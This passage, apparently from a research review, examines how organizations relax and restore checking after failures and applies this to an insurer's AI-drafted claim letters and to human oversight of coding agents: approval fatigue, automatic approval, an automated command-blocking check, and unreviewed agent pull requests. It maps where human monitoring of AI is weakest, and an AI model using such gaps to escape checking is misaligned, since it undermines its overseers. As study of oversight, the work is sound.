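Suppose the insurer normally reads 10 percent of drafts but reads all of them after the storm. If the extra reading fades in this way and d is 12 months, the handlers will be reading about 65 percent of drafts after six months, 43 percent after a year and 22 percent after two years. The 12 months is an assumption. Liu and Triantis built their model from earlier theories and have not checked it against real data, so it gives no estimate of d.

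In the model, attention builds up knowledge about safety, K, which in turn lowers the probability of a serious error. One can write that probability as

P = γ / (1 + e^(p(K − χ)))

where γ (gamma) is the maximum probability and p controls how sharply the risk falls as knowledge grows. The remaining term, χ (chi), is the "safety threshold," the amount of knowledge at which the risk is half its maximum.

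In one simulation, a serious error happens in month 20. Attention jumps and then erodes, while knowledge grows more slowly, peaks later, and then declines. A worse error produces a larger rise in both. In another simulation, attention responds to the probability of an error instead of an actual error. The firm swings between learning and forgetting in shrinking cycles and settles with slightly more knowledge than it had at the start.

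Liu and Triantis also compared a safety-focused firm with a profit-focused one. The profit-focused firm ended up knowing more about safety because it made more errors to learn from, yet it remained the more dangerous of the two. It was bound to be more dangerous because Liu and Triantis gave the safety-focused firm a lower χ, and the formula for P makes errors rarer at any given level of knowledge when χ is lower. The comparison therefore illustrates their assumption but does not test whether a stricter threshold prevents errors.

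The model is probably too optimistic when applied to AI review, because every serious error in the model raises attention. The insurer's managers can respond only to errors that somebody notices, so the firm could stay inattentive for much longer than the model implies.

### How long the lessons of failed launches last

Desai and Peter Madsen estimated how quickly organizations forget what they learn from rocket launches, using more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed. According to strategy+business, organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. After a year, they retained 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure and 34 percent of what they had learned from a success.

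If those rates stayed constant, organizations would lose half of the knowledge from a failure in about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. The researchers inferred these figures from how well past launches of different ages predicted the outcome of later ones. They also found little significant learning from success, according to the University of Colorado Denver. Madsen and Desai add in their abstract that the size of a failure and an organization's earlier experience affected how much it learned.

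A change made after a failure can keep working after people stop thinking about the failure. If engineers redesign a faulty valve, the new design prevents the same explosion for as long as it stays in use, even if nobody remembers why they changed it. Similarly, the insurer could program its payment system to block any transfer where the claimant's name doesn't match the account, and the rule would still work after managers had moved on to other things. Full review doesn't last in the same way, because someone has to do it again every day.

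We cannot tell from the launch records which kind of reset took place, because a better record could follow from a new standard, a new order of priorities, or a few months of intense attention that produced a lasting fix.

### Finding learning in random numbers

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, give a reason to doubt such results altogether. Researchers often predict whether an attempt will fail from running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this method to 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. No learning was possible, but the method still produced a statistically significant pattern in which past failures appeared to make failure less likely and past successes appeared to make it more likely.

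This happens because, when the insurer's drafts are taken in order, the total of wrong drafts stays the same between one wrong draft and the next while the total of correct drafts climbs. The next wrong draft always arrives when the total of correct drafts is at its highest for that stretch, so success appears to cause failure. The true error rate isn't rising, so the estimated effect of past failures has to offset this false effect, which makes past failures appear to reduce the risk.

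Running totals also make the usual significance test unreliable. Chance alone should produce a significant result about 5 percent of the time, but in the simulated data it did so closer to half the time.

Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's study among those with a similar design, along with Baum and Dahlin's work on railroads. They do not claim to have refuted these studies, since each differs from the basic method in ways that may reduce the problem. For example, Madsen and Desai give older launches less weight, so their totals do not simply grow. Even so, the false pattern is uncomfortably close to Madsen and Desai's main finding that organizations learn from failure and not from success.

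Bennett and Snyder then studied about 111,700 liver transplants in the United States, using a method that avoids running totals. When a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same hospital had about a 1.9 percent risk of dying that soon, compared with 1.2 percent overall. The estimate is rough, and earlier deaths made no clear difference. They found no sign of learning from failure, but transplants are very different from rocket launches. A rocket explosion can lead to months of investigation, whereas the next liver patient may arrive within days, and a very sick patient may die even if nobody made a mistake.

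Given these doubts, the figure of 89 percent should not guide anyone's decision about how long to keep full review in place.

### Accidents with more than one cause

What an organization learns may depend on the kind of failure as well as the number. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 310 US airlines that had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 categories and calculated how varied they were with the formula

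H = −Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. H is 0 if every cause is of one type, and about 1.39 if the causes fall equally into four types.

In 1995, a Delta flight attendant was seriously hurt in turbulence, and the only cause was the attendant's failure to sit down as the pilot had asked. A Southwest accident in 1997 had six causes, including birds in an engine, a pilot's badly handled attempt to stop the takeoff, and an attendant who ordered an evacuation without telling the captain.

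Airlines whose past events had more varied causes later had fewer events. Airlines averaged about four events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within individual events was associated with 0.9 fewer, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.7 fewer. An airline with repeated problems of one type later had fewer of that type only if the accidents had a single cause.

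An airline executive gave the researchers an example of how variety might help. Within a year, one of the airline's pilots took off without de-icing the plane, and a maintenance crew forgot to replace some engine covers. The airline could have blamed each accident on the people involved, but when it looked at both together, it noticed that everyone was rushing because the company emphasized on-time departures so much. An insurer in that position would need to reorder its priorities, since replacing one careless handler would not remove the pressure to hurry.

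Airlines whose past accidents had varied causes also had fewer pilot errors later, as one would expect if they had stopped simply blaming pilots. But Haunschild and Sullivan could not rule out that the pilots themselves had learned more from varied accidents.

The benefit went mostly to airlines that flew few types of aircraft. The largest airlines did not improve when their own accidents were more varied, but did improve as the industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that people in complex organizations often do not know what other departments have discovered. If the insurer uses AI for claims, sales and complaints, an outdated policy database could cause a different kind of mistake in each department, and people might not notice that the mistakes have the same cause.

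The study also suggests roughly how long companies keep learning from accidents. The statistical model fit best when it counted the previous year's events fully, those from two years back at two-thirds, and those from three years back at one-third. But other ways of discounting older events gave similar main results, so these weights are not a precise estimate of how quickly companies forget.

### Near misses that look harmless

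Serious accidents are too rare and too damaging to be an organization's main source of lessons. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, asked whether airlines also learn from events that nearly became accidents. They used data from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with its own record, as Rose had done.

The 64 US airlines in the study became safer after their own and other airlines' accidents, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016). They also became safer after near misses of a kind that had caused accidents before, such as a fire on board or ice on the wings. They did not improve after near misses that seemed harmless, such as trouble with a cockpit display, a crew member falling ill, false alarms, or a plane rolling on the runway when it should have stopped.

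Airlines have a practical reason to ignore some near misses. Madsen cites research finding that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. No airline can investigate all of these errors in depth, so it is sensible to start with the kinds that have led to accidents before. But this approach can miss new dangers, which have no such history. This could be an even greater problem with AI, because a newly installed system has hardly any past accidents to compare a strange mistake with, so almost everything that goes wrong may look harmless.

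Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* describes what can happen when people count risky events as successes. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 came in steeply and too fast at Burbank, California, crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. Pilots had used the same "slam dunk" approach successfully before, even though the runway was short for that type of plane. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident.

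Even a careful count of near misses can be hard to interpret. In one month, monitoring equipment at four airports recorded no taxiway collisions, but it recorded moments when two aircraft were within three seconds of a possible collision. Atlanta had the most, with 21, or about 8 for every 100,000 times aircraft came near each other. Memphis had 5, but its rate was about 30. The higher rate might mean that Memphis was more dangerous, or that its controllers were better at handling planes close together.

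Deciding would require knowing what prevented each collision. Similarly, a wrong payment that a handler catches in review is evidence that the insurer's controls work. The $90,000 payment is not evidence of this, because only a typing error stopped it.

Companies also learn very little from each other's near misses if they don't share warnings. In 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed near Washington's Dulles airport, killing 92 people. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines flight had nearly crashed for the same reason. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not spread across the industry, as *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* recounts. Insurers that buy the same AI system could likewise keep such warnings to themselves.

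### Luck and missing reports

As in the railroad research, some of the apparent learning after accidents may be *regression to the mean*, the return to normal after an unusually bad year. Suppose 100 insurers each average five serious AI mistakes a year, and the number varies only by chance. In a typical year, about seven insurers will have nine or more. The next year those seven will average five again, a drop of almost half, and their managers may well credit a new review policy.

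This is a realistic worry for airlines. *Airline Safety*, an earlier statistical study, found that US domestic airlines' accident records differed less than would be expected by chance alone. An airline with a bad record might therefore improve without doing anything differently.

Haunschild and Sullivan considered whether chance could explain their finding on repeated causes. They rejected this explanation because chance would have reduced repeats of every type of accident, not just those with a single cause. This is fair, but it does not cover their main finding about variety. An airline that has many accidents in one period will tend to have accidents with more varied causes, and would probably have fewer accidents later anyway. They adjusted for the number of past events, which reduces this problem.

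Chance could explain the contrast between dangerous and harmless near misses, though less easily. A severe winter could cause both ice on the wings and accidents, and both would decline when the weather improved. Cockpit display problems have little to do with the weather, so they would not follow the same pattern.

This objection applies less to the drug study because it measured what companies did rather than how many errors they made. If a company happened to be doing little testing before an error, chance alone could explain a return to its usual amount afterwards, but not a later decline.

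Reported incidents rose substantially after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced a computerized surveillance system in 1984, and a researcher could mistake this change in reporting for a decline in safety. Haunschild and Sullivan therefore analyzed accidents and incidents separately. In both analyses, varied causes across events were associated with improvement.

Most minor events go unrecorded unless someone chooses to report them. FAA officials told congressional investigators that without two reporting systems, one run by NASA, they would not know about 95 percent of the incidents those systems revealed, according to InvestigateWest's *Free training*. Crews are probably more likely to report a fire than a faulty display. If so, Madsen and colleagues had a less complete count of the near misses that seemed harmless, and the missing reports alone could have hidden some learning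 from those events.

### Looking for a new standard

To detect a new numerical standard after a failure, a researcher would need the organization's written targets from before and after it. For AI, the most useful target would be the error rate at which a company returns to full review. A company may tighten that target without doing much more checking, or the reverse, so the researcher would need to record both.

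How much the handlers review as accuracy recovers would then help separate the three kinds of reset. Suppose the insurer's accuracy was 98.5 percent before the storm, fell to 94 percent, and then returned to 98.5 percent. If the managers have raised the standard to 99 percent and act on it, the handlers should still be reading every draft. If the managers have put accuracy ahead of speed, full review should continue until the queue of claims becomes a bigger worry. If attention has merely faded, the handlers may have gone back to reading one draft in ten while accuracy was still 94 percent.

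## Experiments on near misses and on checking accurate AI

An airline's records can't show for certain what a near miss changed, because they don't show what the airline would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups of people the same job and the same odds, tell only one group about a near miss, and compare what they do next. They can also set a person's aspiration level instead of estimating it, or make an AI system more accurate while keeping everything else the same. But most participants are individuals who spend about an hour on an invented task, and their situation is very different from that of an insurer deciding how many drafts to read.

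### Lucky escapes that count as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly worse only after a failure. They included NASA employees and contractors as well as students, so inexperience does not explain the result. If the insurer's directors think the same way, a claims manager whose AI system sends $90,000 to the wrong person will keep a good reputation as long as the bank happens to reject the payment.

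In further studies, participants made the risky choice themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. People in that group chose a riskier option because the situation felt less dangerous to them.

These people had some reason to feel safer, since every escape is evidence of safety, but that evidence is usually weak. If there were 10 failures in 100 past attempts, three lucky escapes lower the estimated failure rate only from 10 percent to 9.7 percent (10 in 103). Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the probability estimate from applying rules, so one can change without the other. If so, a manager could quote the correct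 error rate and still feel no need to have anyone read the drafts.

Some near misses should make people more worried. Suppose the insurer's AI system makes 1,000 payments and sends four of them to the wrong person, but the insurer recovers all four by luck. If it recovers half of such payments on average, it had only a 1 in 16 chance of recovering all four, and it should expect to lose about two of the next 1,000 payments.

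### "Did not happen" and "almost happened"

People can see the same near miss as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost happened. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who took the first view underestimated the danger and were less likely to take precautions. The second view countered this effect and encouraged precautions.

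The researchers found this pattern in decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and drilling for oil in deep water. It held for people with different levels of expertise in these hazards, so the insurer cannot assume that experienced managers will recognize a near miss.

The insurer's incident log could describe the same near miss as a disaster that did not occur ("Bank rejected payment, no loss") or as one that almost happened ("Only a typing error stopped $90,000 from going to the wrong person"). Both entries are true, but a manager who reads the second is probably more likely to bring back full review. The insurer could require every entry to state what prevented the harm and what would have happened without it.

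Who writes the entry may matter too. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a questionnaire that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of vulnerability or of resilience. The researchers tested 21 statements on 298 people recruited online and kept ten. Scores on the final questionnaire predicted how people responded to a near-miss disaster scenario. So two claims managers with the same accuracy figures and standard could respond differently to the same rejected payment.

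Organizations can influence this tendency. In three studies, subtle messages about accountability, avoiding risk or the project's importance led MBA students, NASA managers and NASA contractors to examine near misses more critically. This fits the airline records, in which carriers improved after near misses that looked dangerous but not after those that looked harmless.

### Accountable for what?

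Research on pilots complicates the advice to make people more accountable. After a close call, pilots can think about how acting differently would have reduced the danger. The researchers predicted that pilots would learn more when they thought this way, and that they would think this way less when they had to answer to superiors in their organization. Both predictions were supported by reports that experienced pilots had written about real incidents, and by experiments in which college students flew a simulator under different conditions of accountability.

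The written reports alone could mislead, because pilots who answer to an employer may fly different aircraft or have other reasons to write cautiously. The simulator experiment avoids much of this problem because the researchers decided who was accountable. But students in a simulator don't risk a license or career, so the experiment may understate how strongly working pilots want to avoid blame.

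More accountability seems to help when people monitor AI. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) reports six experiments with 1,370 participants, including one with 160 service employees. People who were less accountable for monitoring the AI's output were more likely to leave it unchecked and to accept false information. The effect was stronger when the task was complex or the workload was heavy. After a storm, a claims department has complex tasks and a heavy workload at the same time as its AI system is likely to receive unfamiliar claims.

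The pilots and the service employees may have been accountable for different things. A pilot who explains a close call to a supervisor is defending a decision that has already gone wrong, and admitting a mistake could harm the pilot. An employee who must answer for checking the AI's work can avoid trouble by checking it. If this explanation is right, the insurer should hold handlers accountable for reading the drafts assigned to them but keep what they say about a near miss out of their performance reviews. No experiment described here has directly compared the two kinds of accountability.

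### What a higher target does to search

Under Cyert and March's theory, a higher aspiration level should lead to more search, because performance falls short of it more often. *Aspiration Levels and Exploration-Exploitation* reports four experiments that found the opposite. It also cites a 2018 review in which only just over half of studies supported the claim that performance below the aspiration level triggers search.

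Each participant played a manager who invested in one of three product platforms each round. The platforms paid $25, $20 and $15 on average, and any single payoff could be up to $10 higher or lower. Participants had to learn these averages by trying the platforms. The researchers told one group that the previous manager had earned $25 a round, told the other group $20, and asked both to do better. There was no reward for beating the target itself, but the five best performers won $10 gift certificates.

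The target changed what counted as a failure. With a target of $25, the worst platform succeeded only about 5 percent of the time, so players soon learned to avoid it. With a target of $20, it succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and players took longer to learn that it was worse than the others.

In a simpler case with two options, suppose the better option meets a high target half the time and the worse one never does. A player tries each option twice and then picks the one with more successes, tossing a coin if they tie. The better option fails both times with probability 1/4, and the coin then picks the worse one half the time, so the player chooses the worse option 12.5 percent of the time. With a moderate target that the better option meets 75 percent of the time and the worse one 25 percent, that figure is 15.6 percent. The gap widens as the player tries each option more often.

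The first experiment, with 193 people, kept the payoffs stable. In the third, with 73 people, the worst platform became the best after round 30, and the other two each paid $5 less.

| | Target of $25 | Target of $20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable payoffs: times players chose the best platform, of 50 | 29.1 | 26.3 |
| Stable payoffs: times players chose the worst platform, of 50 | 7.9 | 9.9 |
| Stable payoffs: total earnings | $1,109 | $1,083 |
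| Rounds 31–50, just after the change: times players chose the new best platform, of 20 | 4.1 | 8.0 |
| Rounds 31–50: earnings | $399 | $418 |
| Rounds 61–80: times players chose the new best platform, of 20 | 13.8 | 10.1 |

A high target slightly raised earnings while conditions were stable and slightly lowered them just after conditions changed. Earnings differed by only 2 to 5 percent, but behavior differed much more. Players with the high target at first tried the new best platform about half as often as the others, though they eventually overtook them. In the fourth experiment, the worst platform improved while the other two stayed as good as before, so players with the high target had even less reason to look around. They chose the new best platform 3.3 times in 20 rounds, compared with 8.1 times for players with the moderate target.

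Reviewers who choose which drafts to read face a similar problem. Suppose the AI system makes most of its mistakes in storm claims, fewer in theft claims, and hardly any in car claims. Handlers with a demanding target for mistakes found per day would soon stop opening the car claims. That is efficient until a new version of the system starts getting car claims wrong, which the handlers will be slow to notice. They could guard against this by always reading a few drafts of every kind, whatever they have found recently.

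So an insurer that raises its standard after a failure may get more checking of whatever just failed and less of everything else. The comparison is limited, though, because players in these experiments saw the payoff of every choice immediately and for free, which the insurer cannot do. The experimenters also set the players' target, so the results don't show how people choose their own.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

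In the best-known experiment on how AI accuracy affects human effort, from 2022, Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. The AI was much simpler than today's. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, some recruiters had no AI, and others had AI that they knew from the start was right about 75, 85 or 99 percent of the time. Recruiters with the 75 percent AI spent more time on each application, followed its advice less automatically and made better decisions than those with the 85 percent AI. Dell'Acqua called the danger of relying on good AI "falling asleep at the wheel."

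Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, disputes what the study shows about decisions. By Collins's reading of the results, recruiters were right 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the worse AI and 74.4 percent with the better one. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always followed the better AI, so they must have overruled it on at least one résumé in ten, usually wrongly. Collins concludes that these recruiters were, if anything, too alert, and that people should not be making simple predictions of this kind at all.

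The advantage of the worse AI was barely statistically significant on another measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision. Collins doubts that this advantage would replicate, but is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. That finding is also the relevant one for oversight, since an organization can relax its checking whether or not the checking helped.

Collins also noticed that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that the AI had been performing "well," made "some" mistakes and had left the people running it "pleased" with the candidates. The other group read that it performed "very well," made "a few" mistakes and had left them "very pleased." Any of these words, or the accuracy figures, could have caused the difference in effort.

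This flaw is interesting for the study of aspiration levels because an employer who tells staff that it is very pleased with an AI system is telling them how the system's performance compares with the employer's standard. The recruiters may have relaxed because the AI was more accurate, or because their employer seemed more satisfied with it. Collins suggests repeating the experiment with different combinations of words, which could separate the two explanations.

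### Fact-checkers with a confident AI

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues avoids this problem by changing only a number. In July 2024, 1,501 people in the United States each judged 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia. For each statement, they saw the AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a web search. They earned 35 cents for every correct answer and a better chance of winning $20 if their own probability estimates were accurate.

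People took about 47 seconds per statement on average. They took about 40 percent less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it put the odds at 50–50. Agarwal and colleagues note that more precise AI had reduced the recruiters' effort by nearly as much. These reductions do not show satisficing, because someone who weighs effort against its benefits would also spend less time on a statement when there is less to find out. The experiment set no accuracy target, so there was no aspiration level at which people's effort could suddenly fall.

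A follow-up that September compared people who saw the AI's estimates with people who judged the statements without them. Seeing the estimates reduced the time people took by about 8 percent and their use of the search link by about 11 percent. Those who saw them still got 72.3 percent of answers right, compared with 68.9 percent for those who didn't. AI can improve overall accuracy even if it makes people worse at catching its mistakes, as it did in the study of 416 people described earlier. If the AI is usually right, following it more often raises the total score but also lets more of its mistakes through.

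People were also poor judges of when they knew better than the AI. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16 percent were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29 percent were true. When the AI rated a statement's probability of being true below 33 percent or above 69 percent, people would have done better by accepting its assessment. The best arrangement therefore let the AI decide those statements and left the uncertain ones to people. This arrangement was right 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone.

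These figures come from GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model two years later. The best arrangement would still leave some statements to people, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. On this task, then, the right response to better AI would be to check it much less.

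The insurer should be careful about copying this arrangement, because it works only if the AI's confidence matches its accuracy. The researchers ensured this by correcting the AI's confidence estimates using statements they already knew to be true or false. An insurer that stops reading the drafts its AI is confident about also stops collecting the answers it would need to keep those estimates accurate.

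### When mistakes become rare

Accurate AI is harder to check, even for people who are trying, because its errors are rare. In one experiment, people watched short dashboard camera clips and reported whether they saw a hazard. In some sessions half the clips contained a hazard, and in others only 4 percent did. People missed more than twice the share of hazards in the sessions where they were rare.

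A similar effect could reduce the benefit of better AI. Suppose the insurer's handlers read every draft and miss 20 percent of mistakes when 100 drafts in a thousand are wrong, so 20 wrong letters go out. A new version of the AI system cuts the wrong drafts to 20 in a thousand, but because mistakes are now rare, the handlers miss 40 percent of them. Eight wrong letters go out, rather than the four the insurer might have expected at the old miss rate. Customers still get far fewer wrong letters than before, but the handlers' review has become less effective without anyone deciding to relax it.

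This problem differs from the contracting paradox because a bonus may not fully restore reviewers' ability to see rare mistakes. Planting mistakes in the drafts might help with both, since it also makes mistakes more common.

### After the AI fails

None of these experiments has an AI system that works well for a long time and then visibly fails, so they cannot show how much checking would rise after a failure or how soon it would fall again. The experiment with changing platform payoffs comes closest. Players with a high target were slow to respond during the first 20 rounds but had largely adapted after 30. But this measures how long people take to discover a change, not how long they stay alert after one.

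People may not become more alert immediately after a near miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Crash Risks May Spike Immediately After a Near Miss* describes a driving-simulator study by Dariusz Dolinski and Ewa Odachowska. In busy city traffic, people who had just had a near miss were almost three times as likely to crash in the next dangerous situation as people who had not. Reading claims is much less hectic than driving, but a handler who has just caught a $90,000 mistake might reasonably take a break before opening the next draft.

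A single experiment could test both the drop in checking and its return. Researchers would give every participant an AI system that is right 96 percent of the time and tell them so. Checking an answer would take a few seconds. Researchers would tell half the participants that the system used by earlier teams was right 94 percent of the time, and tell the others 98 percent. The first group should feel that their system is doing well and the second that it is doing badly, although the risk is the same for both. If participants understand the task and weigh the time spent checking against the risk of error, the two groups will check equally often, whereas the satisficing hypothesis predicts less checking in the first group.

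After 50 correct answers, the AI would make a serious mistake. For some participants the mistake would do harm, and for others luck would prevent the harm. The researchers would then record how many of the next 100 answers each participant checked. Asking participants what accuracy they would now accept could also show whether they had raised their standard or had only become more alert for a while.

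### From one person to a company

The fact-checkers usually finished within an hour, while claims handlers may review the same system's drafts for years, which gives boredom, loss of skill and changing expectations far more time to build up. But handlers' knowledge of their subject and the risk of losing their jobs could make them check more carefully than the fact-checkers, who lose 35 cents if they are careless.

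The experiments are also better evidence about the handler than about the manager. A fact-checker who skips a search saves her own time, while a manager who cancels a review frees other people's time for other work, such as a long queue of claims. The manager's choice therefore depends on the department's budget and its other goals, which none of the experiments on checking AI varied.

A company can also write rules that do not depend on how anyone feels. Under Dodge's plan, every payment to the wrong person would bring back full review, so nobody would have the chance to make the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley's participants made. But handlers may still read the drafts quickly.

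Companies often add a second reviewer, but this helps less if the two rely on each other. Suppose one reviewer misses 40 percent of mistakes. Two equally careful reviewers whose misses are independent would together miss 16 percent. If each relies on the other and misses 60 percent, together they miss 36 percent, which is hardly better than one reviewer at twice the cost. Experiments by Le and Kunz give some reason to worry about this, because complacency caused a larger drop in people's willingness to oversee the AI when their tasks were highly interdependent.

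Groups also have to agree on what a near miss meant, and experiments on individuals do not show whose view will prevail. Leaders may have a lot of influence on that. According to Design World, a study of problems during NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 found that the agency was better at recognizing near misses when its leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the projects. This agrees with the experiments on messages, and it comes from a real organization. But NASA's leaders did not emphasize safety at random, and they may have done so in years when the problems were already harder to ignore.

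## Usage data and interviews: how people review AI at work

A handler who has worked with the insurer's AI system for a year may check it very differently from one who started last week. Hour-long experiments cannot track that change, but AI developers can see some of it in their logs, and public software projects record who reviewed what. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where people now hand much of their work to *agents*, AI systems that take actions such as editing files and running commands. Checking is harder for the insurer's handlers than for programmers, who can often test code by running it, because handlers have no equivalent test for a letter.

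### Approving less and interrupting more

The most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic. Much of it concerns Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, unless the user had turned on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

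Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more while it was working. People with around 10 sessions did so in about 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

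Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. It found that people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), and people who do that have probably been following the work.

The figures also fit a less reassuring explanation, that users stop the agent less often after they switch to automatic approval. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, which does not count as an interruption. If such a user sees five requests per turn and refuses 3 percent of them, the refusal rate that Anthropic later reported, the user refuses at least one request in about 14 percent of turns. If the same user then switches to automatic approval and interrupts 9 percent of turns, interruptions have gone up, but the user is stopping the agent less often than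 before. The five requests are an assumption, and a real comparison would need to count refusals and interruptions together.

Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes or because they had stopped watching it. The higher success rate favors the first explanation, though Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to judge which tasks succeeded.

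### Who stays, what they do and what the default is

The rise from 20 to 40 percent comes from comparing newer users with experienced ones, who may differ in more than experience. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. The average could rise even if no user's habits changed. Suppose cautious users approve everything automatically in 10 percent of sessions and bold users in 50 percent. If bold users make up a quarter of beginners but three quarters of those who reach 750 sessions, the average rises from 20 to 40 percent.

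Anthropic notes that part of the rise may also come from the default setting. Every new user started with manual approval, and some who wanted automatic approval all along may have taken a while to turn it on. It also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled.

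Better models are another likely cause, since newer versions were available by the time users reached their later sessions. However, Anthropic points out that the longest turns grew steadily between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jump when a new model came out. This is some evidence that people were also getting used to the agent, but turn length doesn't measure the decision to stop approving actions.

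The increase in automatic approval was gradual, but this is consistent with each user suddenly checking less at an aspiration level. If users switch at different times, the average across many of them still changes gradually. A researcher would have to follow individual users to tell whether each one switched suddenly or gradually.

### Later figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the requests. As of June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let the agent run certain kinds of command without asking. Most of those rules were so broad that they allowed almost anything.

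Anthropic takes the 97 percent approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. But it was arguing for a product that replaces the requests, and a rate that high could be right if nearly all commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, which is more telling. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this is not an error rate, but they were clearly reading some of what the agent showed them. The earlier sessions fit this pattern, since users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 percent of those about how to do it.

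Auto mode, the product Anthropic was promoting, uses an automated check to block commands it classes as dangerous. Users originally had to turn it on, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. On August 14, 2026, it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. Anyone who repeats the February study with later data will therefore find far more sessions without manual approval, whether or not users trust the agent more. These sessions still have some oversight, because a company has chosen the automated check and decided what it blocks.

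Companies that dropped approval for each command seem to have done so mainly to save time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. A vendor's customer stories are weak evidence, but they fit what one would expect if managers find accuracy acceptable but speed inadequate.

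OpenAI's *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that weekly use of the company's own agent, Codex, rose sharply in the first half of 2026. The study mainly covers adoption, the kinds of task and the depth of use, which show how much work people hand over. An increase in that work doesn't necessarily mean less oversight, because people could hand over more and still check all of it.

### Who reviews the code that agents write?

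Software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, leave a public record of review. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, which others can comment on before someone merges it into the project.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61.4 percent of them. A person took part in reviewing only 15.9 percent. These figures are less alarming when compared with those for pull requests by people in the same projects.

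| Recorded review, in the same projects | Pull requests by AI agents (%) | Pull requests by people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| By AI only | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| By people and AI | 24.4 | 14.3 |
| By people only | 5.7 | 16.5 |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the pull requests written by agents and about the same share of those written by people. But about a quarter of their comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2 percent of their comments on other people's work. The remaining comments included brief ones such as "thanks" and "looks good to me," which Duma and colleagues had to count in the same category as detailed remarks.

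A developer who asks an agent for a change may read it closely and merge it without leaving a comment, so the lack of a recorded review does not prove that nobody checked it.

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, looked at how many people were involved in 25,264 pull requests from the same collection, dated May to July 2025. In 78.9 percent, one developer both reviewed the agent's work and contributed code to it. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed it and nobody else contributed. The rest, about one in nine, involved two or more people.

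Raida and Hou found that most of these pull requests had a reviewer, while Duma and colleagues found no review for most of them. The results probably differ because Raida and Hou also used records of who merged or closed each request, so a person could count as involved without writing a review. The number of people involved also depends on the project. Projects with five contributors or fewer averaged about 50 agent pull requests in the three months, compared with about six in larger ones, and a developer working alone has no colleague to ask for a review.

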